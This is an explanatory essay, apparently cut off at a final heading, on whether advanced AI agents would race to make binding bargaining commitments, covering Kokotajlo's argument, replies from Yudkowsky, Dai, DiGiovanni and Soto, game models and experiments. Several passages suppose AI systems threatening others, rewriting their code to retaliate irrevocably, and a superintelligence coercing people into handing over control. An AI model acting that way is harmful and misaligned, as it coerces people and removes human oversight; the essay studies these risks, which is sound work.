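# Whether advanced agents would race to commit, and what would settle the question

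## What a commitment race is and what the dispute turns on

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. The term comes from writing on how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another, but the underlying ideas are older and come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The danger is that several agents may bind themselves to incompatible demands, each without knowing what the others have done, and then be unable to back down. Researchers disagree about whether capable AI agents would behave this way. Some think only a foolish agent would, while others doubt that anyone has found a way to avoid the problem, even in theory.

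### Commitment in two small games

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options, so that it will act as announced even when it would then prefer not to. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that giving up options can help an agent in bargaining, and the game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or hold. Each does best by holding while the other swerves, and both do worst if both hold. The exact numbers in the table below are arbitrary; the first in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

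| | B swerves | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A holds** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver should hold if they expect the other to swerve, and swerve if they expect the other to hold. So there are two stable outcomes with opposite winners (and a third in which both drivers randomise), and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view, so that A can no longer swerve. B must now either swerve for −1 or crash for −10, so B swerves, and A gets +1 by having given up the option to swerve. This works only if B sees A throw out the wheel and can still swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same time, each has made a move that would have won on its own, but neither can swerve, so they crash.

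The demand game is a little closer to real bargaining because it allows a compromise. Two players divide 10 units, and each names a claim. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both players get what they claimed. If the claims add up to more than 10, each player loses an amount d. The fair share is 5, and h is a high demand, set at 8 for now.

| | B claims 2 | B claims 5 | B claims 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
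| **A claims 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A claims 5** | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | −d, −d |
| **A claims 8** | 8, 2 | −d, −d | −d, −d |

Without the row and column for 5, this is a form of Chicken. Once A has claimed 8 and cannot withdraw, B can have 2 or lose d, and claiming the fair share of 5 would lose d. If B had committed to 5 first, A's best claim would also have been 5. So even a player who wants only a fair share has a reason to commit early. But committing before learning more also has a disadvantage, whose size we can call k. A player who commits early relies on its current understanding of the game and of what counts as fair, which is obvious when the players split 10 identical units but much less obvious when they want different things.

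### Kokotajlo's argument

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI systems that can rewrite their own code. Its argument starts with the best-responder, an agent that does whatever gives it the best outcome given what the other side has already fixed, regardless of history or whether someone's malice shaped its options. (Kokotajlo calls this agent a "consequentialist", in a narrower sense than the usual philosophical one.) This makes it, in Kokotajlo's terms, both a bully and a coward. It threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it gives in to credible threats when that is its best option, as it usually is.

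When two such agents meet, each has a reason to commit first, because the other will then adapt to its commitment. Reputation often weakens this incentive, since even a best-responder can see that giving in today invites more demands tomorrow. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes are sometimes high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, for agents to disregard this. He also thinks committing first can remain an advantage in repeated games, and cited the folk theorem, according to which a very wide range of arrangements can be stable if players expect punishment for departing from them. When a reader asked how the theorem showed this, he replied that he had not meant it as proof. His intuition was that if both players start out expecting player 1 to punish any departure from player 1's favourite arrangement, player 1 will get that arrangement, and committing early is one way to create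 that expectation.

"First" here depends mainly on what an agent knew when it committed, rather than on the date. Each agent makes choices as it learns about the other, either by observation or by working out what the other would do. A commitment counts as early if the agent made it before learning what the other had committed to. Two agents can therefore both be early, even if one acted years before the other.

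An agent that thinks longer makes better commitments, and Kokotajlo grants that agents will take this into account. He argues that they will still commit too early for the good of the group. He compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass, which makes the pot grow, or to stop and take the larger part of it. Both do well if both keep passing, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents would be better off collectively if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner. He gives the same answer to the objection that a clever agent would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. The pressure to be early makes agents choose their commitments when they are less clever than they will later become.

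In the last step, the agents' commitments become locked in. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. Neither sets out to exploit anyone, but they define bullying slightly differently because each has picked a different textbook rule for fair division. When they meet many years later, neither can let the other's demand go unpunished.

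The philosopher Derek Parfit told a story with a similar ending in 1984. One of two people on an island has a bomb and is disposed to carry out every threat, and so enslaves the other. The slave escapes by becoming disposed to ignore all threats, which ought to make threatening pointless. But the bomber forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave brings a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to ignore that threat.

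Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would be more prone to commitment races than people, who seldom make or face devastating threats. His main reason is that people are bad at binding themselves. They can break an oath, whereas an AI system might be able to alter its own code so that it retaliates forever. He adds that an AI system's threats may be easier to believe, its victims may be less able to hit back, and reputation may restrain it less. He expects the pressure to be greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and influence one another only by predicting what the other will do. An agent's reasoning is visible in such bargaining, so it cannot bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more chance it has to learn of a demand and give in.

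One often-proposed remedy is for agents to become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, instead of re-optimising afterwards. It would carry out a threat, or refuse to give in to one, if that was part of the policy. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as another way of entering the race, because it means making a great many commitments at once, which gives best-responders a reason to do it quickly.

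He described these claims as "weakly held" and said that he did not expect disastrous commitments by default, but that the stakes justified far more thought. By September 2020 he had added a note ranking the problem among the most important things to think about.

### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, answered in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet a counterpart that seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. If someone demanded 6 units, Yudkowsky would accept slightly less than five times in six, so the demander would get slightly less on average than the 5 units from a fair split. Making the demand earlier would not help, because his chance of refusing does not depend on who spoke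 first. He is especially suspicious of any theory in which the agent that has thought less gets 9 units, and he recommends treating that conclusion as a sign of a mistake in the reasoning.

Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this, but his argument is about agents that best-respond. An agent that turns down 4 units on principle, when refusing leaves it with nothing, is not one of them. He asks which sort of agent people will build. He wrote that an expert asked for an account of rationality will offer an existing theory that tells the agent to best-respond. An AI system might have such a theory built in, or learn it early from its surroundings, since best-responding works well when there is nobody to bargain with. The system may already have started committing by the time it can change itself into something wiser.

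Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, is more pessimistic about the theory itself. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and it seemed to him that the others who worked on it had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general rule for making decisions, even an informal one. He thought it quite possible that the solution, if there is one, looks like everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they can, or like a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky conceded in reply that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need to have. I think this concession is the most important part of the exchange, and people who cite only Yudkowsky's first comment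 miss it.

Kokotajlo came to share Dai's doubt that any simple decision theory would do well here, but remained fairly hopeful about what will happen. He argued that hardly any real agents start out as pure best-responders, because evolution and culture give them defences against exploitation. Agents have an incentive to make aggressive commitments when others are likely to give in, but if many others won't, those commitments lead to damaging fights and the incentive reverses. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare where governments function. Dai thought this was too optimistic, because people do give in to threats, including empty ones, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. A human exploiter also has to keep the victims alive and working, whereas a superintelligent one could demand that they build an AI loyal to it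 and hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that a good share of the really nasty conflicts he could imagine came from deference to humans. He expects capable agents to cope, on the whole, but still treats the problem as a top priority.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness, objected to Yudkowsky's position on different grounds. In his comment, DiGiovanni suggested that the crux is whether all superintelligent agents would converge on the same way of making decisions and would expect one another to do so. He thinks there is a substantial chance that they would not. Well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in the standard thought experiments, and many bargaining problems have several outcomes with a claim to being the fair one.

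In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) considered an agent that commits to a fair demand and refuses unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argued that this solves the problem only if virtually every capable agent adopts the same policy or the counterpart chooses its own policy as a best response to this one. The second assumption is odd, because the fair agent is itself deliberately not best-responding to anyone. Its counterpart may have reasoned the same way and committed to a high demand because it expected most others to comply. If the two then fight, both end up worse off than if they had made a deal, but each may still have made a sensible bet given what it knew beforehand. Updatelessness does not remove the difficulty, because two agents that each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's are playing Chicken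 with simultaneous moves.

Soto pressed the symmetry further by describing a player that inspects its counterpart's notion of fairness and punishes the counterpart for every unit of difference from its own. This player is trying to shape the other side's incentives, just as Yudkowsky is. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would not play in a way that rewards the other side for being one level more sophisticated, and that he would refuse anyone who tried it on him: "Sucks to be them!" Soto pointed out that the one who refuses also goes without. And the principle that nobody should gain by outmanoeuvring the other is itself a notion of fairness, which a young superintelligence might not share if it believed that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever it did.

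I think DiGiovanni and Soto have the better of this exchange. They have not shown that races are likely, and DiGiovanni does not think they are. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since more counterparts will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But both deny that anyone can simply assume this. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, is a small example of the risk in assuming it. The post proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist influence just by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating.

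### The questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about what bargaining agents would gain, know and be disposed to do. A race requires several conditions to hold at once, and theory or experiment could at least partly show whether each one does.

1. Does committing early pay better than waiting? Kokotajlo thinks it often does for the individual agent, though less so the more of its counterparts refuse to be pushed around. Yudkowsky thinks it gains nothing against a competent one.

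2. Would ideal bargainers settle on the same fair division? Refusing unfair demands keeps the peace only if the two sides draw the line in roughly the same place. DiGiovanni and Soto see no guarantee that they would.

3. Does the first mover keep its advantage when the other side sees the commitment imperfectly, or has to pay to look? One commenter under Kokotajlo's post observed that a driver in a blindfold cannot react to a discarded steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is a commitment too.

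4. Can AI systems verify one another's commitments? Kokotajlo expects credibility to come much more easily to them than to people. DiGiovanni has pointed out that reading another system's code is not enough, because one must also check that this code really governs what the system does.

5. Can a commitment stay open to revision and keep its force? Several commenters proposed commitments with exceptions for whatever the agent had failed to think of. Kokotajlo's worry is that finding the right exceptions takes a long time, and that a cowardly agent will end up making one for whoever threatens it.

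6. What do trained agents actually demand, and do they use commitment devices when they have them? Kokotajlo fears that developers will build best-responders, knowingly or not. He also thinks that agents rarely start out that way, and Dai that they may inherit human weaknesses.

7. Does the value of committing first grow or shrink as agents become more capable? Yudkowsky expects the advantage to disappear once both parties pass some minimum level of sophistication. DiGiovanni doubts that capability alone would do it, because the obstacle in a bargaining problem is another agent, and that agent may be getting more capable as well.

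## When committing early pays better than waiting

Whether it is better to commit early or wait depends on what the other side does, as the ten-unit demand game shows. Each player can either commit to the high demand h before learning anything about the other's choice, or wait and see. If both wait, they split the 10 units evenly. If only one commits, the other sees this and takes what is left, which is its best response. If both commit, their demands clash and each loses d.

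| | B waits | B commits to h |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 10 − h, h |
| **A commits to h** | h, 10 − h | −d, −d |

This is again a game of Chicken. Committing yields h − 5 more than waiting if the other player waits, and 10 − h + d less if the other player commits. So there are two stable outcomes, each with a different leader, and the game doesn't determine which one occurs.

There is one stable outcome that treats them alike. In this mixed equilibrium each player commits with some probability q, at which the other does equally well by committing or waiting. If B commits with probability q, A can expect:

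- (1 − q)h − qd from committing
- 5(1 − q) + q(10 − h), which simplifies to 5 − q(h − 5), from waiting

The two are equal when q = (h − 5)/(5 + d). Substituting this into the second line gives each player's expected payoff, 5 − (h − 5)²/(5 + d). The players receive all 10 units between them in every outcome except a clash, so clashes account for the whole shortfall below 5.

With h = 8 and d = 0, q is 0.6. The players clash by both committing 36% of the time, and each expects 3.2 units. With d = 10, q falls to 0.2, they clash only 4% of the time, and each expects 4.4 units. Both players do better on average when clashes are more destructive, because they risk committing less often. Larger demands make both players worse off. If h = 10 and d = 0, q reaches 1, so both players always commit and neither gets anything.

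The payoffs so far have included no penalty for committing before learning more. Subtracting a penalty k from the payoff to committing gives q = (h − 5 − k)/(5 + d). The payoff to waiting is still 5 − q(h − 5), so anything that lowers q makes both players better off.

| h = 8 | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, k = 0 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |
| d = 0, k = 1 | 0.4 | 16% | 3.8 |
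| d = 0, k = 2 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.4 |
| d = 10, k = 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.4 |
| d = 10, k = 1 | 0.13 | 1.8% | 4.6 |
| k = 3, any d | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The race ends when k reaches h − 5, because at that point even a player who is sure the other will wait gains nothing by committing. This threshold quantifies the balance Kokotajlo described between the pull to commit and the motive to learn more first. In his account the pull to commit is stronger, which means k is usually smaller than h − 5.

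All this assumes that a player who waits will give in. Suppose instead that the waiting player refuses a demand of h with probability r, and that each side loses d after a refusal. Leaving k aside, committing then beats an even split only if r is below (h − 5)/(h + d). For h = 8, the threshold is 37.5% when d = 0 and about 17% when d = 10. Yudkowsky's policy is to keep r just above this threshold for every unfair demand. Such a policy needs fewer refusals when d is larger, but each refusal then does more harm.

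### Early in what an agent has learned

Here, as in *The Commitment Races problem*, "early" refers to the order in which agents learn and reason (sometimes called logical time), not clock time. If A fixes a demand on Monday and B fixes one on Friday without hearing about A's, the game is the same as if they had chosen simultaneously.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, explains why an agent shouldn't treat its own conclusions as moves that the other side will see, even when agents can predict each other. A driver in Chicken may reasonably believe "if I am going to hold, the other driver already expects it", since both can work out what a rational driver does. It doesn't follow that if the driver were to hold, the other would expect it and swerve. If both drivers make this mistake, they both hold and crash. Gibbard illustrates the mistake with someone good at arithmetic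 who has won prizes of $58 and $67 but can collect them only by giving the correct total. Whatever total this person works out will be correct, but deciding to arrive at $130 won't make the prizes worth $130.

Letting the agents read each other's programs doesn't settle who leads either. Gibbard imagines two robots that can see each other's programs and must each jump on one foot. One robot wins if they choose the same foot, and the other wins if they don't. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would win. Bargaining is less purely competitive, so both predictions could in principle be correct ("A holds, B yields"). But if each program tries to finish predicting the other before it chooses, at least one will have to choose without a prediction. A program that does get a prediction is in the follower's position.

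That position can be a disadvantage. Someone deciding alone never expects to lose by having more information, because they can ignore it. In bargaining, the other side may know that you will have the information and act on that. If A knows that B will see A's demand and then best-respond, A should commit to 8, which leaves B with 2. A can't exploit B's response this way if A knows that B can't see the demand.

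*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this with a game in which two players divided 100 points. Player A made a demand, then player B made one, and both got nothing if the demands totalled more than 100. In the main version, B first decided whether to see A's demand, and A knew what B had decided. The 72 participants in this version played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. At first fewer than 40% of B players refused to look, but by the end more than 85% did. When B refused, both players nearly always asked for 50, and B earned 46.3 points on average. When B looked, A asked for 63.3 on average and B earned 31.2, about 15 points less than when B refused.

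Refusing to look helped only because A knew about it. In a version where A didn't learn of B's decision, B players who refused earned 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked, and most B players chose to look. Poulsen and Roos found no lasting difference in behaviour when B instead decided after A had made the demand, which changed the order of events but not what either player knew.

### Models in which agents choose when to commit

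Economists have studied the choice of when to commit mainly among firms setting their output and negotiators making demands. Depending on the assumptions, their models result in one side committing first, both sides committing, or delay.

Hamilton and Slutsky's 1990 model is close to the ten-unit example. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) describes the model and then tests it. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm can fix its output in period 1, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or wait until period 2 and see what the other did. A firm that moves alone in period 1 (the Stackelberg leader) can produce a lot and leave its rival (the follower) to cut back. If neither firm randomises, there are three stable outcomes: either firm leads, or both fix in period 1 the equal output that simultaneous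 choice would produce (the Cournot outcome). Hamilton and Slutsky ruled out the equal outcome because fixing that output early never does better than waiting and sometimes does worse. The prediction that one firm will lead depends on ruling out such strategies, and it doesn't determine which firm that will be.

Waiting is more attractive when there is something to learn besides the rival's choice. Spencer and Brander (1992) studied firms that can fix their output before they know how strong demand will be. A firm that does so can influence its rival, but it can't adjust if its forecast turns out wrong. Committing early is profitable when demand is fairly predictable, but with enough uncertainty firms do better to stay flexible. The loss of flexibility corresponds to k in the ten-unit example.

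In Crawford's 1982 model, two negotiators make demands at the same time and may be able to back down from them. If the demands are incompatible, each negotiator privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that disagreement can occur in this model, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if large losses from backing down are unlikely. Weaker commitments make disagreement harder to avoid because an aggressive demand risks little when it will probably not bind the person who makes it, so both sides are tempted to try one.

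In the ten-unit example, suppose that an attempt to commit sticks with probability s, and that a player whose attempt fails ends up in the same position as one who waited. If B attempts to commit, A does better by attempting too whenever s is less than (h − 5)/(5 + d), which is the same expression as q. With h = 8 and d = 0, both players attempt to commit whenever attempts stick less than 60% of the time. If they can demand all 10 units and a clash does no harm beyond the lost deal, the threshold rises to 1, so both players attempt to commit if there is any chance that an attempt will fail.

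Ellingsen and Miettinen reached this result in 2008. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, contrast it with an earlier model in which commitments always work, players may wait, and one player or the other takes almost everything. When success is uncertain, the only equilibrium is for both to attempt to claim the whole sum. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, both succeed 81% of the time, and the result is deadlock. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, this outcome also depends on the assumption that the parties can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin. Mutual commitment also depends on what the parties know about each other. Chlaß and Miettinen report that if backing down has a known cost and involves no chance, the models they survey end in efficient agreement, and commitment typically affects only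 who gets how much.

In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), commitment builds up gradually. Before a deadline, two players announce what they intend to do. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the penalty for changing grows as the deadline approaches, and each player sees everything the other has done. Eventually the penalty outweighs anything a player could gain by changing. In a standoff, the player who would gain less by backing down reaches that point first. The other foresees this and gives way from the start. Caruana and Einav prove that such two-player games almost always have a single outcome, which doesn't depend on who moves when, as long as both can move often enough.

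Suppose that in the ten-unit example A would lose 4 units in a clash and B would lose 10. At h = 8, backing down from a clash would improve A's payoff by 6 and B's by 12. If changing an announcement carries the same penalty for both players, Caruana and Einav's answer is that A becomes locked in first and gets the 8 units without a clash. The mixed equilibrium gives nearly the opposite answer, because B, who has more to lose, commits with probability 0.33 and A with probability 0.2. Caruana and Einav's answer seems more believable for agents that can watch each other and revise their positions, but it requires each to know what the other stands to lose. It also fails in the symmetric case, where the order of moves can matter, and it doesn't extend to all games with three or more players.

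Even this model allows for delay. In one application, a firm wants to keep a competitor out of a new market. In some cases the firm prepares for a price war, waits until the competitor can no longer afford to enter, and then drops the preparations. The delay is costly, although neither firm has any private information. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), delay arises because commitments expire at random and negotiators can make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers he calls familiar, who would not stick to a plan that both would rather renegotiate, agree immediately, but that some other equilibria involve delay.

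The strength of commitment may also affect the terms of a deal. Dutta's model leads to Ehud Kalai's bargaining solution as the penalty for conceding becomes very large. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur found that outcomes approach a generalised Nash solution as commitment power disappears.

### What people do

Huck and colleagues tested Hamilton and Slutsky's prediction with 70 students in Berlin, in a study published in a journal in 2002. Participants acted as firms, each with a randomly chosen partner every round. Thirty of them played about 30 rounds with outputs from 3 to 15. The other 40 played 10 rounds of a simpler version in which they could produce only 6, 8 or 12. In that version, a lone leader who produced 12 could earn 72 while the follower earned 36. Both earned 64 if they produced 8 each, and nothing if they produced 12 each.

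Participants committed early in 61% of decisions in the larger game and 34% in the smaller one, but they rarely tried to exploit the lead. In only about 5% of outcomes in either game did one firm produce the leader's output and the other the follower's. The most common classified outcome was the equal one. In the smaller game's mixed equilibrium, each player commits to 12 with probability 2/11, or 18%. Participants did so in 38 of 400 decisions (9.5%), about half as often.

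The leaders did badly because followers punished them. In the smaller game, 27 participants committed to 12 while their partner waited, and 17 of those partners produced more than their best reply. A partner who produced 8 instead of 6 gave up 4 points and reduced the leader's earnings by 24. Committing to 12 earned 51.8 points on average, compared with 62.6 for waiting. In the larger game it earned 32.5, compared with 53.5 for waiting and 59.4 for committing to the equal output of 8, the highest average of any choice. Followers there grew less submissive with experience. A best-responder cuts its output by about half a unit for each unit the leader adds, but in the second half of the sessions followers raised theirs by 0.44. They also punished aggressive leaders who had chosen to go first more harshly than followers in an earlier experiment had punished leaders assigned to that role.

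Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer another possible explanation, fitting the data with a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. At realistic levels of reasoning, the model rules out the leader-follower equilibria and produces equal outcomes, along with some early commitments to outputs between the equal level and the leader's. Which explanation is right matters for AI. If people fail to exploit the lead because they don't think far enough ahead, more capable agents might exploit it. If followers' willingness to punish protects them, the outcome among AI agents depends largely on whether they share that willingness. Participants seemed to understand the smaller game well and still avoided leading, which suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation.

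Bargaining experiments also support this. In one version of Poulsen and Roos's game, B always saw A's demand before responding. The report gives the share of B players who asked for more than was left, so that both got nothing. The middle column below gives the refusal rate at which a larger demand would earn A no more on average than asking for 50, assuming that a demand of 50 always succeeds.

| A's demand out of 100 | Break-even refusal rate | B players who refused |
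|---|---|---|
| 65 | 23% | about 22% |
| 70 | 29% | 32% |
| 75 | 33% | 35% |
| 80 | 38% | 70% |

The participants almost certainly weren't calculating these thresholds, and the close match may be partly luck. But their refusals removed nearly all the gain from an unfair demand, much as Yudkowsky recommends. The refusals also meant that players in this version missed out on about 16% of the money.

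Chlaß and Miettinen gave people a more direct way to commit. Their 288 participants divided 12 euros over 16 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could announce a binding minimum before hearing the proposal. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer the same 2 euros they would get without an agreement, but nobody did. Responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros across the two versions with commitment, and the most common was exactly half.

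In the other version both players could commit at the same time, as in a commitment race. Proposers had nothing to gain from this in theory but committed anyway, again mostly to half. In later rounds players lost almost none of the money in either version with commitment, while they kept losing money to refusals in the ordinary game without it. So people did commit before knowing what the other side had done, but this rarely led to a clash because nearly everyone had the same division in mind. The experiment is weaker evidence that agents who disagree over what is fair would avoid clashes.

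### What to measure in advanced agents

In the ten-unit formulas, the most informative quantity is probably r, the rate at which an agent refuses demands of different sizes after learning that the other side can't withdraw them. Comparing r with (h − 5)/(h + d) shows whether committing against that agent yields more than waiting. Researchers would need to measure r at both high and low values of d, because an agent that readily refuses when little is at stake may give in when a clash would be disastrous.

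The loss k is harder to measure. One way is to have an agent choose a commitment after different amounts of thinking or with different amounts of information, then compare how well the commitments perform against the same range of counterparts. The difference in performance between an early and a late choice estimates k, in the same units as h − 5. The estimate should include losses from misjudging what the other side considers fair, which a game with 10 identical units leaves out.

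Two other quantities are s, how often an attempted commitment holds, and how accurately each agent estimates the other's d. Based on the models, clashes seem most likely when commitments are unreliable or the stakes are private. Outside the laboratory, the other side may also see a commitment only imperfectly, which changes its value.

Finally, a test should separate logical time from clock time. Researchers could keep the order of moves fixed and vary only whether an agent learns of the other's commitment, then vary the order while keeping the information fixed. They could also let the agent refuse the information while the other side watches. A best-responder that understands its position should refuse, as most of Poulsen and Roos's participants eventually did. An agent whose demands don't depend on the other side's commitment would have no reason to refuse.

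## Whether ideal bargainers would settle on the same fair division

Most participants in the bargaining experiments regarded half the money as fair, which is an obvious standard when both sides value the same thing in the same way. When the sides value it differently, several rules for dividing it could reasonably be considered fair. Two agents who each commit to no more than a fair share, but calculate that share by different rules, can then together demand more than there is.

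### Two rules and the axiom that separates them

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from all feasible ones. Its inputs are each division's utility to each side (a number representing how much an agent values an outcome) and what each side gets if they fail to agree.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from different axioms. Their rule gives each side the same ratio of settlement payoff to ideal payoff, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* defines that ratio.

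Suppose A and B are dividing a resource and get nothing if they disagree. A values a share x at x, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. B values the remaining share, 1 − x, at √(1 − x), so extra units matter less to B the more it has. An even split would give A 50% of its best possible outcome and B about 71%, and both rules correct for this by giving A more than half.

- Under Nash's rule, the product x√(1 − x) is largest when 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets two-thirds.
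- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each side's best possible outcome is worth 1, so x = √(1 − x). That means x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.618.

| | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 |

If A commits to its share under Nash's rule and B to its share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their claims total 104.9% and can't both be met. Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which picked different textbook rules, are in this situation. If A and B swap rules, their claims total 95.1% and both can be met.

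The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both meet three conditions. They never leave both sides worse off than they could be, they treat the sides alike when their positions are alike, and they don't depend on the units chosen for utility. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls solutions that meet these conditions "standard". Nash's is the only standard solution that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that is also monotonic.

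Independence means that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. If a law caps A's share at two-thirds, Nash's rule still gives A two-thirds, because that division is still available. But the cap lowers A's best possible outcome, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule A's share falls from 61.8% to 48.1%, even though the cap still allows 61.8%.

Monotonicity means that B shouldn't end up with less if B's opportunities improve, so that B can do at least as well as before whatever A gets. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the bargainers can randomise between options, the best compromise gives each side 0.75, and either can get 1 only if the other gets nothing. A new option then appears that gives A 1 and B 0.7. B's opportunities have improved, but Nash's rule selects the new option, and B drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise B to about 0.77.

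So defenders of each rule can give an example in which the other looks unreasonable, and no standard solution satisfies both axioms. *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (Bruner 2018) describes independence as somewhat controversial and considers two further rules, one that equalises the two sides' gains and one that maximises their total. If the gains are amounts of the resource, equalising them gives A 50% in the worked case. Maximising total utility gives A 75%, but this rule isn't standard because its answer depends on the units used to measure each side's utility. With three or more parties, the idea behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also lead to two different answers. Equalising everyone's ratio and maximising the smallest ratio give the same result for two bargainers, but the philosopher David Gauthier showed that they can differ for three.

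### Graded rejection

Yudkowsky's policy of graded rejection allows for disagreement about fairness. An agent following it refuses an unfair demand just often enough that the demander gains nothing by making it. For instance, when the fair share is 5 of 10 units, the agent accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time.

In the worked case, A demands 66.7% and B thinks A is entitled to 61.8%. B should accept with a probability just below 0.618/0.667, so it refuses about 7.3% of the time. If B instead demands a utility of 0.618 and A thinks B is entitled to 0.577, A refuses about 6.6% of the time. Either way, the chance of conflict falls from certainty to about 7%.

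The agent that refuses is the one that loses. When A makes the demand, A expects 0.618, which is what B thought A should have. B expects 0.927 × 0.577 = 0.535, although it could have had 0.577 by always accepting. A best-responder would therefore always accept, which would give A good reason to demand more next time. The refusing agent also has to know how the other agent values its share, or it will refuse at the wrong rate. For example, if A wrongly assumed that B's utility was proportional to B's share, A would refuse about 13% of the time instead of 6.6%.

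The risk is only 7% because the two rules nearly agree. Other pairs of rules do much worse.

| A's rule | B's rule | Total claims | Refusals when A makes the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 104.9% | 7% |
| Greatest total utility | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 113.2% | 18% |
| Nash | Equal shares | 116.7% | 25% |
| Greatest total utility | Equal shares | 125% | 33% |

Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to avoid outright conflict, which DiGiovanni discusses in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Each side lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with the division it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for that side and very slightly worse for the other. The two sides settle where their lists meet.

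In the worked case, if the harm to the other side is negligible, the lists meet where A gets 61.8% and B gets 33.3%. Each side receives what the other thinks it deserves, and the remaining 4.9% is wasted. Neither can gain by exaggerating its idea of fairness, because its payoff depends on the other side's standard. For agents that fear a destructive conflict, a certain loss of 4.9% is much better than a 7% chance of such a conflict.

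DiGiovanni objects that both sides must agree to the procedure. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, which is confident that an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down in ordinary bargaining, and which doesn't consider conflict very bad. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear the worst outcome and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would then have to verify how Friendly would have behaved if Clippy had opted out, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

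*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed something similar for two superintelligences that commit without looking at each other. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus an amount equal to half of its own shortfall. If both claim 51%, both end up with 47%. The total loss is three times the overlap between the claims, or about 15% of the resource in the worked case. The post's author expected superintelligences to make claims that nearly match, but then found a flaw in the argument that nobody would gain by committing to an extreme demand. An agent seems to lose nothing by yielding to a counterpart that committed before it could know the agent would yield. If agents yield in such cases, committing to an extreme demand in ignorance becomes advantageous again, and the race may return.

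### Whether reasoning leads to one rule

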